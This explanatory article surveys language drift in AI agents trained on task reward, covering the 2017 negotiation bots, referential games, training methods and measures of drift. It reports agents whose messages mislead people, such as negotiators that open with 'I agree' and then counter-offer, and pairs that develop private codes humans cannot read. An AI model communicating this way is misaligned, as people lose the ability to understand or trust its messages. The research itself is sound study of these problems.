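# Structural, semantic and pragmatic language drift in communicating AI agents, and the games that measure it

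## How agents that speak a human language are trained on task reward

Language drift is the movement of an artificial agent's messages away from human language during further training. It can occur when researchers teach a neural network to write a human language, such as English, from text written by people, and then train it on a task where only the outcome is scored. The agent's messages may become ungrammatical, its words may change meaning, or its sentences may stay fluent and true but convey something that no person would take from them. The agent may still do its task well with the partner it trained with, but people can no longer rely on understanding it.

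### The negotiation agents of 2017

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known case, negotiating agents from Facebook's AI research laboratory. Two agents saw the same pool of five to seven objects (books, hats and balls) and had to divide it by exchanging typed messages in English. Each agent had private values for the objects, which the researchers drew so that the whole pool was worth 10 points to each agent but the two could not both score 10. When one agent marked the conversation as finished, each separately output its version of the deal, and both scored zero if the versions conflicted.

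The team collected 5,808 human negotiations in English on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and trained a recurrent network to reproduce them word by word. The network wrote fluently but compromised too readily. The team then had it practise against a copy of itself and updated its weights according to the points it won. Updating both partners this way "led to divergence from human language", so the team froze one and trained only the other. They also added one update on human dialogues after every four reward updates.

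The reward-trained agent averaged 7.1 points against the frozen imitator's 4.2, whereas two imitators playing each other had split the points almost evenly. It averaged 4.3 against people, slightly less than the plain imitator's 4.7, because fewer negotiations ended in a deal. Its English seems to have stayed close to the human dialogues. Perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about each next word of human text, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. A perplexity of 5.47 is like choosing among five or six equally likely words. Lewis and colleagues cautioned that even this rise might reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English.

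The strongest version of the agent, which also simulated possible continuations before each turn, had a habit of opening a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then making a counter-offer, which annoyed human partners. The messages were grammatical, but these openings no longer meant that the agent accepted the offer. The researchers guessed that, because such openings come near the end of human dialogues, the agent had learnt that they raise the odds of acceptance.

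The lines that made the experiment famous look nothing like this. They appeared in June 2017 in an article for The Atlantic, which Nextgov also ran as *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017), but they are in neither the paper nor Facebook's announcement that month. A bot called Bob says "i can i i everything else", and one called Alice replies "balls have zero to me to me to me", repeating "to me" to the end of the line. Snopes quotes a slightly different wording of Bob's line from a later magazine story, so the exact text is uncertain. The lines most likely came from the early runs in which both partners were being trained. In a statement printed by Snopes, the researchers said that in "some initial experiments" they rewarded the bots only for achieving their goal, and that after thousands of conversations the bots used words in ways people would not.

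The transcript is famous, but it supports only limited conclusions. The agents' messages are plainly no longer grammatical. A Facebook spokesperson told The Atlantic that such talks sometimes still ended in a deal, so the agents may have conveyed something useful. But the article doesn't list the objects, their values or the final division for this negotiation, so readers can't tell whether the repetitions counted anything. Dhruv Batra, one of the paper's authors, gave a reporter the hypothetical example of writing "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item, but he wasn't interpreting the transcript. In the Language Log post *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017), the linguist Mark Liberman likened the transcript to what Google Translate produced from nonsense input. Recurrent networks of that period easily fell into loops, which may explain some of the repetition.

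By the start of August, the press was treating the story as a cause for alarm. IBTimes UK's *Facebook shuts down AI experiment* is typical, and The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) collected wilder examples, including the Sun's "Are machines taking over?" The Register blamed the episode on "a software bug". By the researchers' account, though, the training had worked as they set it up, because the agents earned points for the deal and none for using English. The researchers stopped those runs, added training on English and carried on. In a post reported by Business Standard, Batra called the coverage "clickbaity" and pointed out that changing the parameters of an experiment is not "shutting down AI".

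### Pretraining, then reward

Most later studies reduce the exchange to a single message. The speaker sends a message about something the listener needs to know, and both are rewarded if the listener acts correctly. In the most common version, the referential game, the speaker describes a target picture and the listener must pick it out from a set that includes wrong candidates, called distractors. The design goes back to the signalling games of the philosopher David Lewis. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) still defines it in much the same way. The speaker samples a message given the target, and the listener scores the target and every distractor against that message. In other versions, the listener translates the message or uses it to answer a question.

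Agents can learn such a game from scratch. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) gave two networks a vocabulary of 10 or 100 meaningless symbols and rewarded them with 1 point when the receiver chose the right image and 0 otherwise. The pairs reached 99 to 100 per cent success in the basic game. Some used only two symbols, roughly one for living things and one for the rest.

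That is not drift, since there was no human language to leave. Drift needs a first stage, pretraining, in which the speaker learns from human text. Lee, Cho and Kiela, in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), used translated sentences for this; Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020), used picture captions. More recent captioning work such as *Emergent Natural Language with Communication Games for Improving Image Captioning Capabilities* (2025) keeps the same order. Only then does the second stage begin, in which task reward adjusts weights that already produce English. That stage maximises the expected reward:

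$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,[R(s,a)],\qquad m\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s),\quad a\sim\lambda(\cdot\mid m)$$

Here *s* is the situation, *m* is the message that the speaker π, with weights θ, samples for it, and *a* is the action that the listener λ takes after receiving the message. (For brevity, the formula omits the listener's other inputs.) The reward *R* depends only on the situation and the action, so the message affects it only through what the listener does. If the speaker writes "hat" for every ball and "ball" for every hat, and the listener has made the same swap, every action and reward stays the same.

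With nothing to hold the language in place, it drifts as training changes the network's weights. In the simplest form of reward tuning, the reward adjusts the same weights that produce the network's English, so a change that helps with the task also alters how the network writes. Lazaridou and colleagues (2020) describe the result as catastrophic forgetting of the "core knowledge" of language.

The details of the reward vary. In Lee and colleagues' game, the speaker translates French into English, the listener translates that English into German, and the reward is the log-probability that the listener assigns to the correct German sentence. This reward is more fine-grained than a right-or-wrong score, but it does not directly measure the quality of the English. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) analyses a related setup in large reasoning models, where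 only the final answer is rewarded.

### How the speaker learns from a score

A network normally learns by gradients, which means the training program computes how a tiny change in each weight would change the result and shifts the weights in the better direction. But when the speaker picks a word, a tiny change in its weights either leaves the word the same or switches it to another. The program therefore can't compute a smooth gradient from the listener's action back to the speaker's weights.

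Policy gradient methods get around the obstacle by trial and error. In REINFORCE, the method most of these studies use, the speaker samples a message word by word from its own probabilities and receives a score when the game ends. If the score is higher than an estimate of the speaker's usual score, the update makes every word of the message more likely in the same circumstances, whether or not that word helped. If the score is lower, the update makes them all less likely. For example, when a speaker writes "hat hat" and the listener happens to choose correctly, both uses of "hat" become more likely. Many researchers also add an entropy bonus, a small reward for varied word choice, so that the speaker keeps trying new wordings.

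REINFORCE requires only the score from the listener, so the listener could in principle be a person. Brandizzi's (2023) review of the field, *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*, lists high variance and instability as weaknesses of REINFORCE.

The Gumbel-softmax estimator, which two groups published in 2017, replaces trial and error with an approximation. It adds random noise to the speaker's score for each word in the vocabulary, then converts all the scores into weights that sum to one, instead of picking the highest-scoring word as ordinary sampling would. The listener receives a blend of words in those proportions, say nine parts "hat" to one part "ball". Because the blend changes smoothly with the scores, a gradient can pass from the listener's error through the message to the speaker. As a temperature setting approaches zero, the blend approaches a single word. In a common variant,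 the listener receives only the top word, and the blend is used only to calculate the gradient.

Brandizzi lists several studies in which this estimator outperformed REINFORCE. It requires a listener that the training program can differentiate through, so the listener cannot be a human. With either method, the speaker learns which messages get the listener to respond in the way the task rewards. How a person would read those messages does not affect training unless the listener reads as people do.

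### Joint and fixed listeners

A joint listener trains alongside the speaker. In Lee and colleagues' translation game, the listener learns to produce the right German from whatever English the speaker sends, so it adapts if that English becomes odd. The swap of "hat" and "ball" depends on this kind of joint training, because the swap is rewarded only if both agents make it.

A fixed listener learns to interpret messages beforehand and is then frozen. In 2020, Lazaridou and colleagues trained one on the human captions that best distinguished the target from the distractor. They expected less drift with this listener because the speaker has to write messages that work under a roughly human interpretation to earn its reward.

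In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) judge that freezing the listener largely prevents changes of meaning, but that a speaker can still exploit statistical quirks in the listener. Their own experiment shows that grammar can also deteriorate. A speaker summarised a passage, a frozen listener answered a question from the summary alone, and the speaker's reward was a score for the answer minus a penalty for the summary's length. The speaker moved towards telegram style, leaving out function words such as "the" and "of". When the penalty was instead based on how improbable the summary was under the listener's model, the grammar stayed similar to that of the original model. Both rewards included a property of the message itself, and the choice of property had a considerable effect on the grammar.

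Researchers can also model the listener more closely on people. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) trains a speaker to describe images and computes its reward from a listener model's estimates of where human listeners would look.

### Four kinds of measure

An agent can earn a high reward however much its language has drifted, so researchers need another way to examine its messages. The easiest is log-likelihood. A language model trained on human text gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and the logarithms of these probabilities add up to the message's log-likelihood. Log-likelihoods are negative, and those closer to zero mean more typical text. With natural logarithms, a drop of 1 means the message is about 2.7 times less probable. Some papers report the negative log-likelihood (NLL), for which lower is better. Total log-likelihood falls as messages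 get longer, so a fair comparison needs messages of similar length or an average per word. Perplexity is another way to express that average. Lewis and colleagues used it to measure how well the agent predicted human messages, rather than how well a model of human text predicted the agent's.

BLEU scores a text from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a human reference. It counts how many of the text's short word sequences, usually one to four words long, also occur in the reference, and it penalizes texts that are too short. Lee and colleagues use it on the English message to track drift and on the final German to track success. Their speaker tended to repeat the same token over and over, and such padding lowers the score, so they capped each English message at the length of its French source. A correct paraphrase also scores low if its wording differs from the reference.

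A grounding probe is a separate model, trained on pictures with human captions, that tests whether a message fits what it should describe. One type ranks a set of pictures by how well they match the message. Another is a language model that also takes the picture *i* as input and scores the message *m* by its log-likelihood given the picture, log *p*(*m*|*i*). A fluent caption of the wrong picture should score well under a plain language model but badly under a grounding probe.

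The simplest way for people to judge the messages directly is to take the listener's place. In a further experiment from 2016, Lazaridou and colleagues alternated the game with ordinary training in naming objects, then showed people 298 pairs of pictures, each with the word that the sender had used. People chose the right picture in 68 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. In one pair, the sender used "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and all ten people who saw it chose correctly. The researchers had included only pairs on which the sender's trained partner succeeded.

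## What structural, semantic and pragmatic drift mean

People understood that "dolphin" referred to a stretch of sea, although it was the wrong word. Conversely, a message in faultless English can mislead its reader. Researchers therefore consider separately how well formed a message is, whether it is true of the thing it describes, and what a reader concludes from it.

### From two kinds of drift to three

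In 2019, Lee and colleagues distinguished syntactic from semantic drift. They wanted to keep a speaker's messages in English during reward training, and one obvious remedy was to add a reward for text that a language model considers probable. This reward constrains grammar but not meaning. In their example, the intended message is "2 elephants and 1 lion". Without any constraint, a pair of agents might settle on "floopy globber". A constraint on syntax alone would permit "democracy is a political system", if the listener had learnt to read it as two elephants and a lion. If a further constraint tied the words to a picture, the message might become "a pair of elephants and a large feline". These messages are invented, but the team's translation agents did show a milder case of semantic drift when they began to use "punk" for "child".

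A year later, Lazaridou and colleagues expanded the distinction into a taxonomy by adding pragmatic drift. They used "structural drift" for what Lee's team had called syntactic drift, which concerns a message's "fluency and grammaticality with respect to natural language". Semantic drift concerns the message's "adequacy with respect to the literal semantics of the target". Pragmatic drift is the divergence of "a human's interpretation of the message from the interpretation a speaker will assume". They measure structural drift by log-likelihood under a plain language model, and semantic drift with a grounding probe. They consider pragmatic drift the hardest to capture automatically, so they approximate it by subtracting the success rate of human listeners from that of the joint listener.

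An invented example shows how the kinds differ. The target picture shows a black dog asleep on a sofa, and the distractor shows a white dog asleep on the same sofa. Before reward training, the speaker writes "A black dog is asleep on the sofa". After training, it might write any of these:

| Message | Kind of drift | Fluent? | True of the target? | A person picks | The trained partner picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
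| "dog black black sofa sleep sleep" | Structural | No | Yes | The black dog | The black dog |
| "A white dog is asleep on the sofa" | Semantic | Yes | No | The white dog | The black dog |
| "A dog is asleep on the sofa" | Pragmatic | Yes | Yes | Either, at random | The black dog |

In the semantic case, the two agents have swapped "black" and "white". In the pragmatic case, they have come to use this sentence for the darker picture and "The dog is sleeping on the sofa" for the lighter one. Both sentences are true of both pictures, so a person can only guess which picture the agents mean.

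The gap between the partner's success and the person's is widest for the swapped colour, where the person is wrong every time. So this proxy for pragmatic drift also widens with semantic drift, and it would widen with grammar bad enough to confuse people. Lazaridou and colleagues recognised this. Their widest gap came from agents that had invented a code from scratch, and those agents' messages were also neither fluent nor accurate. To isolate pragmatic drift, they limited a speaker to captions that people had written for the target, and the gap still appeared when both agents could adapt. One such caption, "Mike has a hat", was true of both pictures, but the trained listener still chose correctly.

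Semantic drift is hard to identify from a single message, because a message can be false without any word having changed its meaning. In the same study, a captioning model that had never received a task reward wrote "mike is wearing a hat" for a picture in which Jenny was wearing it, which was simply a mistake. When a reward-trained speaker wrote "tree" for the ground, the researchers interpreted it as a shift in the word's meaning. To distinguish drift from a mistake, one needs to see the same substitution across many pictures, and preferably a listener that responds to it.

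### Definitions that look elsewhere

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, credit the 2020 taxonomy but replace pragmatic drift with "functional drift", in which the language "results in unexpected actions", as when an agent agrees on a deal and then makes another trade. Pragmatic drift concerns how a listener understands a message, whereas the broken deal concerns what the speaker does after sending one. Suppose a bot writes "I agree to two books" and then claims three. If its trained partner has learnt to expect three, the sentence has acquired a private meaning, and the case is also pragmatic drift. If the partner expected two, as a person would, the sentence has kept its usual meaning and the bot's action contradicts it. A researcher would have to examine the partner's behaviour to tell which had happened. Lu and colleagues measured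 grammar and meaning in their experiments, but did not measure functional drift separately.

Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, look for changed meanings in the listener. In their strategy game, an instructor sends orders and an executor carries them out. The instructor can choose only from the 500 most frequent orders in a collection of human games, so its messages stay well formed whatever happens in training. Semantic drift appears when the executor receives "create spearman" and produces a swordsman. For a simpler game with two messages and two actions, they give an exact criterion. Let *a* be the action that message *m* describes in English, and *E*(*a*|*m*) the probability that the executor takes it. The executor has drifted if

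$$E_{\text{before}}(a\mid m)>\tfrac12\quad\text{and}\quad E_{\text{after}}(a\mid m)<\tfrac12 .$$

The threshold is clear but coarse, because an executor whose obedience fell from 95 to 55 per cent would not count as having drifted, even though the change would be noticeable to anyone giving it orders.

A speaker that has drifted misleads people who read its messages, and a listener that has drifted misinterprets people who give it orders. Both problems arise if the two agents have swapped the meanings of two words, but if a researcher freezes one agent, only the other can change. Stöpler and colleagues credit their frozen listener with limiting semantic drift because it "cannot adapt to innovations in the protocol introduced by the speaker". They seem to mean a change that both agents share. Under the 2020 definition, however, a speaker can drift semantically on its own, for instance by sending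 a false description that happens to trigger the right response in a frozen listener.

A newer definition applies to a whole vocabulary. In *NeLLCom-Lex*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2025) trained agents to name colours with single English words. For each word, they averaged the coordinates of all the colours the agents gave that name, did the same for people, and took the distance between the two averages. They define semantic drift as the mean of these distances. For agents that could see the distractors throughout, it rose from 20.3 after training on human examples to 47.3 after reward training. The agents' words thus moved further from their human meanings during reward training, even as their vocabulary grew from about 13 words to 34, closer to the 49 in the human data.

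### Meaning as belief

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, started from a different problem. They wanted to translate messages that agents exchange as lists of numbers, for example in a game where two cars must cross a junction without seeing each other. They needed an account of meaning that would cover such messages and English alike, so they identified a message's meaning with the belief it induces in a listener. If we leave out what the listener can observe for itself, that belief is

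$$\beta(x\mid m)=\frac{p(m\mid x)\,p(x)}{\sum_{x'}p(m\mid x')\,p(x')}$$

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of situation *x* before the message arrives, and *p*(*m*|*x*) is how often speakers of the language send *m* in that situation. The measure of difference between two messages is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the beliefs they produce, averaged over contexts. It is zero when the beliefs are identical and grows as they differ more.

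The same calculation can compare two readings of one message, the trained partner's and a person's:

$$D=\sum_x \beta_{\text{partner}}(x\mid m)\,\log\frac{\beta_{\text{partner}}(x\mid m)}{\beta_{\text{person}}(x\mid m)}$$

Suppose the two dogs are equally likely beforehand, and each listener is 99 per cent sure whenever the message points that listener to one dog. With natural logarithms, *D* is then 0 for the ungrammatical message, about 0.64 for the private convention and about 4.5 for the swapped colour. On this account, structural drift need not change the meaning, and semantic and pragmatic drift differ only in degree.

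Andreas and colleagues also proved that, in an idealised game with rewards between 0 and 1, preserving beliefs limits the reward lost through translation. A listener who hears a translation and takes the best action given the resulting belief loses at most √(2*D*) of the reward on average. If *D* is 0.005, the loss is at most 0.1. For values of *D* as high as those in the dog example, the limit exceeds the maximum reward, so it is of no use.

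The reverse does not hold, because a listener can act correctly on a false belief. Andreas and colleagues illustrate this with two languages, one that has a name for each of three shapes and one that has only "many" and "few", for the number of sides. The listener must pull a lever according to the shape's size, and the target is a large hexagon. "Many" is true of the hexagon but also covers a small shape, while "few" applies only to a large one. A translator would have to render "hexagon" as "few", which is false, to get the listener to pull the right lever. Andreas and colleagues call this behaviour-based approach to meaning "pragmatic", but the word has a different sense in "pragmatic drift".

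The example also shows a weakness in using task success to detect drift. If both dogs were black, one on the sofa and the other on the floor, "A white dog is asleep on the sofa" would still lead most people to the right picture, so swapping the words "black" and "white" would not affect the score.

### Why the kinds mix, and some hard cases

In ordinary training, the reward changes weights that affect both grammar and word choice, and Lu and colleagues found that their measures of the two tended to worsen together. Broken grammar can also leave a sentence with no literal meaning to judge. A speaker in the 2020 study wrote "mike is jenny on the the tent", and it is hard to say what picture would make that true. The measures also overlap. A language model conditioned on the picture gives low scores to bad grammar as well as to sentences that don't fit the picture. A plain language model's scores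 also depend partly on meaning, so it can give a low score to "A sofa is asleep on the dog", which is grammatical but improbable.

Researchers have separated the kinds of drift more cleanly mainly by restricting what the speaker can send. The fixed list of orders and the one-word colour names rule out bad grammar, and the human captions also rule out most falsehoods. These experiments show that one kind of drift can occur without another, but they can't show how often this would happen if the speaker could write anything.

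Some messages are hard to classify even with full knowledge of how the agents use them. Lu and colleagues count "is cat?" in place of "is it a cat?" as structural drift, but people write notes and headlines in much the same telegraphic style, and readers understand them. The classification depends on the text used for comparison. A language model trained on full captions would probably give "black dog, sofa" a lower score than one trained on headlines. Code-switching, or changing languages within a conversation or sentence, is hard to classify for the same reason. "Ein schwarzer Hund is asleep on the sofa" would score badly under an English model, but a reader who knows German and English would understand it fully.

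Whether jargon counts as pragmatic drift depends on the reader. A vet might write "The dog is in lateral recumbency" to mean that it is lying on its side. The sentence is fluent and true, but if the distractor showed a dog lying on its chest, many people would have to guess. Their low score would look like pragmatic drift, while vets would show none. The 2020 definition refers to "a human's interpretation" without specifying whose. One reasonable distinction is that people outside the pair of agents use jargon and can explain it, whereas a drifted convention may exist only in the two networks' weights.

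A word that broadens its meaning may be harder to catch. If agents begin to use "dog" for foxes as well, their messages about dogs remain true, and a grounding probe can detect the change only if it includes foxes. Zhang and colleagues found that "pink" covered a wide range of shades when reward training used only sets of clearly different colours, and a much narrower range when the colours were similar. Their drift measure compares averages, so it would miss a word that widened evenly around the same centre. They measure breadth separately, as the average distance between the colours a word covers.

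Narrowing a word's meaning can count as either semantic or pragmatic drift. Suppose "dog" has come to mean only black dogs. "A dog is asleep on the sofa" is still true of the target in ordinary English, but a person can't tell which picture it describes. This is the same as the pragmatic example, except that a word has changed its meaning. The case is pragmatic drift if the criterion is literal truth, but semantic drift if it is word meaning. The agents' behaviour on these two pictures fits either description.

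### Human language change and conceptual pacts

Linguists use "semantic drift" for ordinary changes in word meaning in human languages. Jacob and colleagues give the examples of specific terms becoming general, general terms becoming specific, and words for parts coming to refer to wholes. Brandizzi quotes the linguist Edward Sapir, who described drift in human language as a "cumulative shifting in some special direction" that was only relatively random.

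"Semantic drift" has other uses in AI research. *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling and Semantic Dynamics Analysis* (2026) measures drift within a single text, as the distance between its opening and the semantic centre of the whole. Other writers apply the term to generated text that strays from its topic or from the facts, even though such text may use every word in its normal sense.

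Some changes in agents' language resemble changes in human language. The meaning of "pink" widened or narrowed depending on the distinctions the agents had to make, and linguists have traditionally explained broadening and narrowing in human languages by similar needs. Other changes look quite unlike human ones, as when one of Zhang and colleagues' agents switched from "olive" to "purple" for a shade that people called "sage". Human words also change within a community whose members must keep understanding one another, while a pair of agents only need to understand each other. Jacob and colleagues trained one executor with several instructors partly because of evidence that words are less likely to disappear from a language when more people speak it and when they use the words more often. Zhang and colleagues simulated only two agents at a time and a single generation, so their results are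 evidence about how need can change a word's meaning, but not about how a change spreads.

Pairs of people also form private conventions, which the psychologists Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark called conceptual pacts in 1996. Two people who keep referring to the same object tend to settle on one expression for it, and with it a way of looking at the object. *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) notes that word choice varies a great deal between conversations but little within one. For example, two friends sorting photographs might start calling a large black dog "the bear", which would confuse someone who joined them late. Lazaridou and colleagues use the idea of conceptual pacts to explain how a trained pair of agents can attach extra meaning to a true sentence.

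Agents' conventions differ from people's conceptual pacts, which *When conceptual pacts are broken* describes as "temporary, flexible agreements" about how to view an object. A person with a new partner can return to "the black dog", and a puzzled partner can ask what "the bear" refers to. In a one-message game, the speaker's convention is part of its weights, so it sends a stranger the same message, and the stranger can't ask what it means. The convention may also depend on something people would never think to mention, and Lazaridou and colleagues suggest pixel intensity as one possibility.

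Brennan observed that people often adopt a computer system's terms when they converse with it. Someone who had worked with a drifted agent for months might therefore understand it well, and a test with that person would underestimate the drift. Lazaridou and colleagues guarded against this by giving human listeners a mix of messages from several speakers in each session, so their human scores are closer to what a newcomer would score.

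## Games in which the correct meaning of every message is known

Readers can disagree about whether an English message has drifted. Some researchers avoid this problem by studying games in which they know in advance what every message should mean. They can then count how often an agent misuses or misunderstands a message, and in the simplest game they can calculate when reward training will reverse a message's meaning.

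### Two messages and two buttons

Jacob and colleagues analyse a game in which the speaker sees either a triangle or a square and sends one of two messages, "push red" or "push blue". The listener then pushes a button. Both agents earn a point if the listener pushes red for the triangle or blue for the square.

A single number describes each agent. The speaker names the right button with probability θ<sub>I</sub>, and the listener pushes the button that the message names with probability θ<sub>E</sub>. (The subscripts stand for "instructor" and "executor", the paper's names for the two agents.) The pair succeeds when both agents follow English, and also when neither does, because the two errors cancel out:

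$$P(\text{success})=\theta_I\theta_E+(1-\theta_I)(1-\theta_E)$$

Training moves each number in the direction that raises the expected reward. Jacob and colleagues take half of this probability as the expected reward *J*, which affects only the speed of learning. The gradients are then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_I}=\tfrac12\theta_E-\tfrac12(1-\theta_E)=\theta_E-\tfrac12,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_E}=\theta_I-\tfrac12 .$$

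How each agent changes therefore depends only on what its partner does. If the listener follows English more than half the time, the speaker moves towards English. If the speaker names the wrong button more than half the time, the listener earns more by pushing the other button, and so moves away from English.

Proposition 1 in the paper states that the listener ends up fully reversed, with θ<sub>E</sub> = 0, whenever the two starting values sum to less than 1. Adding the gradients shows why. The sum of the two values changes at the rate θ<sub>I</sub> + θ<sub>E</sub> − 1, so a sum below 1 keeps falling and a sum above 1 keeps rising. Meanwhile the difference between the values shrinks, and the agents end up together at 0 or together at 1. (The proof assumes that training proceeds in very small steps.)

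If the listener starts at 0.6 and the speaker at 0.3, the pair initially succeeds 46 per cent of the time. The speaker's gradient is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 and the listener's is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the listener moves away from English twice as fast as the speaker moves towards it. By the time the listener has fallen to 0.5, the speaker has reached only about 0.33. Both values then fall to 0, and success climbs from 50 to 100 per cent. The listener, which was mostly right at first, ends up pushing blue whenever it receives "push red", and the pair earns full reward. If the speaker had started at 0.45 instead, the two starting values would have summed to 1.05 and both agents would have settled on English.

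Two agents that both start above 0.5 will not end up reversed in this game, because their values sum to more than 1. They risk reversal if one starts worse than chance. That could easily happen if only the listener had learnt from people, which Jacob and colleagues describe as the typical way to prepare such agents. If the speaker's starting value were random between 0 and 1, a listener starting at 0.6 would end up reversed 40 per cent of the time.

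### Adding a task with opposite rewards

Proposition 2 adds a second task in which the listener should push blue for the triangle and red for the square. Each task has its own speaker, but both tasks share one listener. The two speakers start as copies, so if the first names the right button 30 per cent of the time, the second does so 70 per cent of the time, because its task is the opposite.

The two speakers' effects on the listener cancel out at first. The first speaker's errors reward the listener for doing the opposite of what it is told, and the second speaker's accuracy rewards it equally for doing what it is told. The listener therefore stays at 0.6, which is enough to move both speakers towards English. As they improve, the listener's gradient becomes positive, and the listener moves towards English too. The outcome depends only on whether the listener starts above 0.5.

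The reversed code is just as rewarding with the second task, since all three agents could swap the two messages and still earn full reward on both tasks. The second task removes only the initial push toward that code, and only because the speakers start as copies. If one speaker started by naming the right button 30 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, the listener would move away from English from the outset, and the same equations would end in a reversal.

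The agents are also very simple. Each has only one number, so it must treat "red" and "blue" alike. It cannot reverse one word and keep the other, or send the same message for everything. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that such agents "bake in" the assumption that different signals should trigger different behaviour, and they leave more general games to future work.

### A strategy game with 500 fixed orders

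Jacob and colleagues tested multitask training on large networks in MiniRTS, a strategy game from *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions* (Hu, Yarats and colleagues, 2019). A player gathers resources, trains units such as swordmen, spearmen, cavalry, archers and dragons, and tries to destroy the opponent's town centre. The listener controls every unit, and the speaker picks each order from the fixed menu of 500, so only the meanings of the orders can drift.

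Both agents first learnt by imitation from 5,392 games in which two people played these roles. Reward training then gave them 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss or draw, and no reward for obeying orders. In single-task training, one speaker and one listener trained under the original rules. In multitask training, one listener trained with three speakers, each playing under different rules about which units are strong against which. In one version, swordmen have the attack strengths that dragons have in the original.

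Under the original rules, the imitators won 30.3 per cent of their games against programmed opponents, the single-task pair won 65.7 per cent and the multitask pair won 76.5 per cent. The team then gave the listeners new partners to test whether they still understood orders as people do. One partner was the original imitator, which had never received a reward and so had kept the human meanings. The others had trained for versions D, E and F of the game, which neither listener had played.

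| Listener's partner | Rules | Single-task listener | Multitask listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker it trained with | Original | 65.7 (86.9) | 76.5 (90.6) |
| The imitator of people | Original | 48.4 (59.2) | 60.7 (67.2) |
| A speaker trained for D | D | 74.8 (85.9) | 88.3 (89.1) |
| A speaker trained for E | E | 57.5 (68.7) | 72.9 (76.6) |
| A speaker trained for F | F | 73.2 (83.8) | 87.3 (92.3) |

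*Percentage of games won; figures in brackets are for three times as much training.*

### Weak orders or changed meanings?

With the imitator as speaker, the single-task listener won 48.4 per cent of its games and the multitask listener won 60.7 per cent. Jacob and colleagues took this as evidence that the multitask listener had drifted less. But the imitator is a poorer strategist than a speaker trained to win, and even a listener that understood English perfectly would lose games by following poor orders. The choice of orders strongly affects the win rate. In version D, the multitask listener won 88.3 per cent of its games with a speaker trained for that version, 41 per cent with one trained for a different version and 33.2 per cent with a random one.

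The two listeners also lost similar amounts in the swap, 17.3 points for the single-task listener and 15.8 for the multitask one. The multitask listener was 10.8 points ahead before the swap and 12.3 points ahead after it. On these figures alone, it might simply be the better player.

The figures for longer training are better evidence of drift. The multitask listener had played the standard number of games in each of three versions, so it had three times as much practice as the single-task listener. When the single-task pair also played three times as many games, it won 86.9 per cent together, about ten points more than the multitask pair after standard training. With the imitator, however, its listener won only 59.2 per cent, slightly less than the multitask listener's 60.7. The extra practice raised the single-task pair's own win rate by 21 points, but raised its listener's win rate with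 the imitator by only about half as much.

Some of the lost gain may come from changed meanings, and some from specialization. A listener that always works with one speaker can become expert at the few plans that speaker favours without misunderstanding any order. Training a listener with reward alongside the frozen imitator would have separated the two effects by showing how many games can be won with the imitator's orders, but the team reports no such pair.

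The speakers trained for D, E and F had learnt to win under those rules, so weak orders are a less likely explanation there. The multitask listener won 13 to 15 points more than the single-task listener after standard training, and 3 to 9 points more after longer training. But the multitask listener had practised under three sets of rules, which may have prepared it better for a fourth.

### What the listener builds

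A more direct test compares the unit an order names with the unit the listener trains. The team sent both listeners orders from a random speaker and kept the cases in which the order named a unit to create, build, train or make and the listener trained a unit of any type. For each unit named, they calculated how often the listener trained each type. The rates for mismatched types add up to 2.98 for the single-task listener and 1.98 for the multitask one.

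If the table covers peasants and the five fighting units, a listener that always trained the wrong unit would score 6. Averaged over the units, the single-task listener would then have trained the wrong unit about half the time, and the multitask listener about a third of the time.

Some of this mismatch may not be drift. Hu and colleagues note that several orders can apply at once and to different units, so a listener told to build archers may be right to keep training peasants under an earlier order. Jacob and colleagues give no total for the listener before reward training, so the table can't show how much of the mismatch the reward caused. The difference between the two listeners is more informative, because both received orders sampled in the same way.

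Some words changed more than others, and Jacob and colleagues single out "swordman". They suggest that spearmen are slightly stronger overall, so a listener that trains spearmen when told to train swordmen wins a little more often, and the reward reinforces the mistake. This is plausible but untested. In the published attack strengths, swordmen beat spearmen, spearmen beat cavalry and cavalry beat swordmen by equal margins, so the advantage would have to come from some other feature of the game. The suggestion also doesn't explain the opposite substitution, training swordmen in response to "create spearman", which is the paper's example of semantic drift.

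In the button game, English and the reversed code earn the same reward. But if Jacob and colleagues are right about spearmen, a listener that trains spearmen when told to train swordmen earns more than one that obeys, even if the speaker never changes. The listener may then still represent the word's meaning correctly and be overriding a poor order. Games against an army of spearmen, where swordmen are the better choice, could test this. A listener that still trained spearmen there when told to train swordmen would probably have changed the word's meaning. Multitask training should weaken the incentive to substitute in either case, since a substitution that wins games under one set of rules can lose them under another.

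### Swapping in an expert

A partner swap is easier to interpret when the new speaker is an expert, because a drop in the listener's score can't then be due to poor messages. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) used this test in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*. In one of their games, the listener had to pick the described picture out of ten. They alternated rounds of reward training with rounds of imitating English captions, and tracked the listener's score on correct English messages. Most rounds of reward training lowered that score, and the next round of imitation raised it above its earlier level.

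Lowe and colleagues also trained groups of 50 agents and, for each group, taught a single listener to imitate it. This listener did well with other similarly trained agents whether its group had started from 1,000 captions or 10,000. But the listener from the 10,000-caption group did significantly better with the expert. Success with similarly trained agents was therefore a poor measure of how well the listener understood English.

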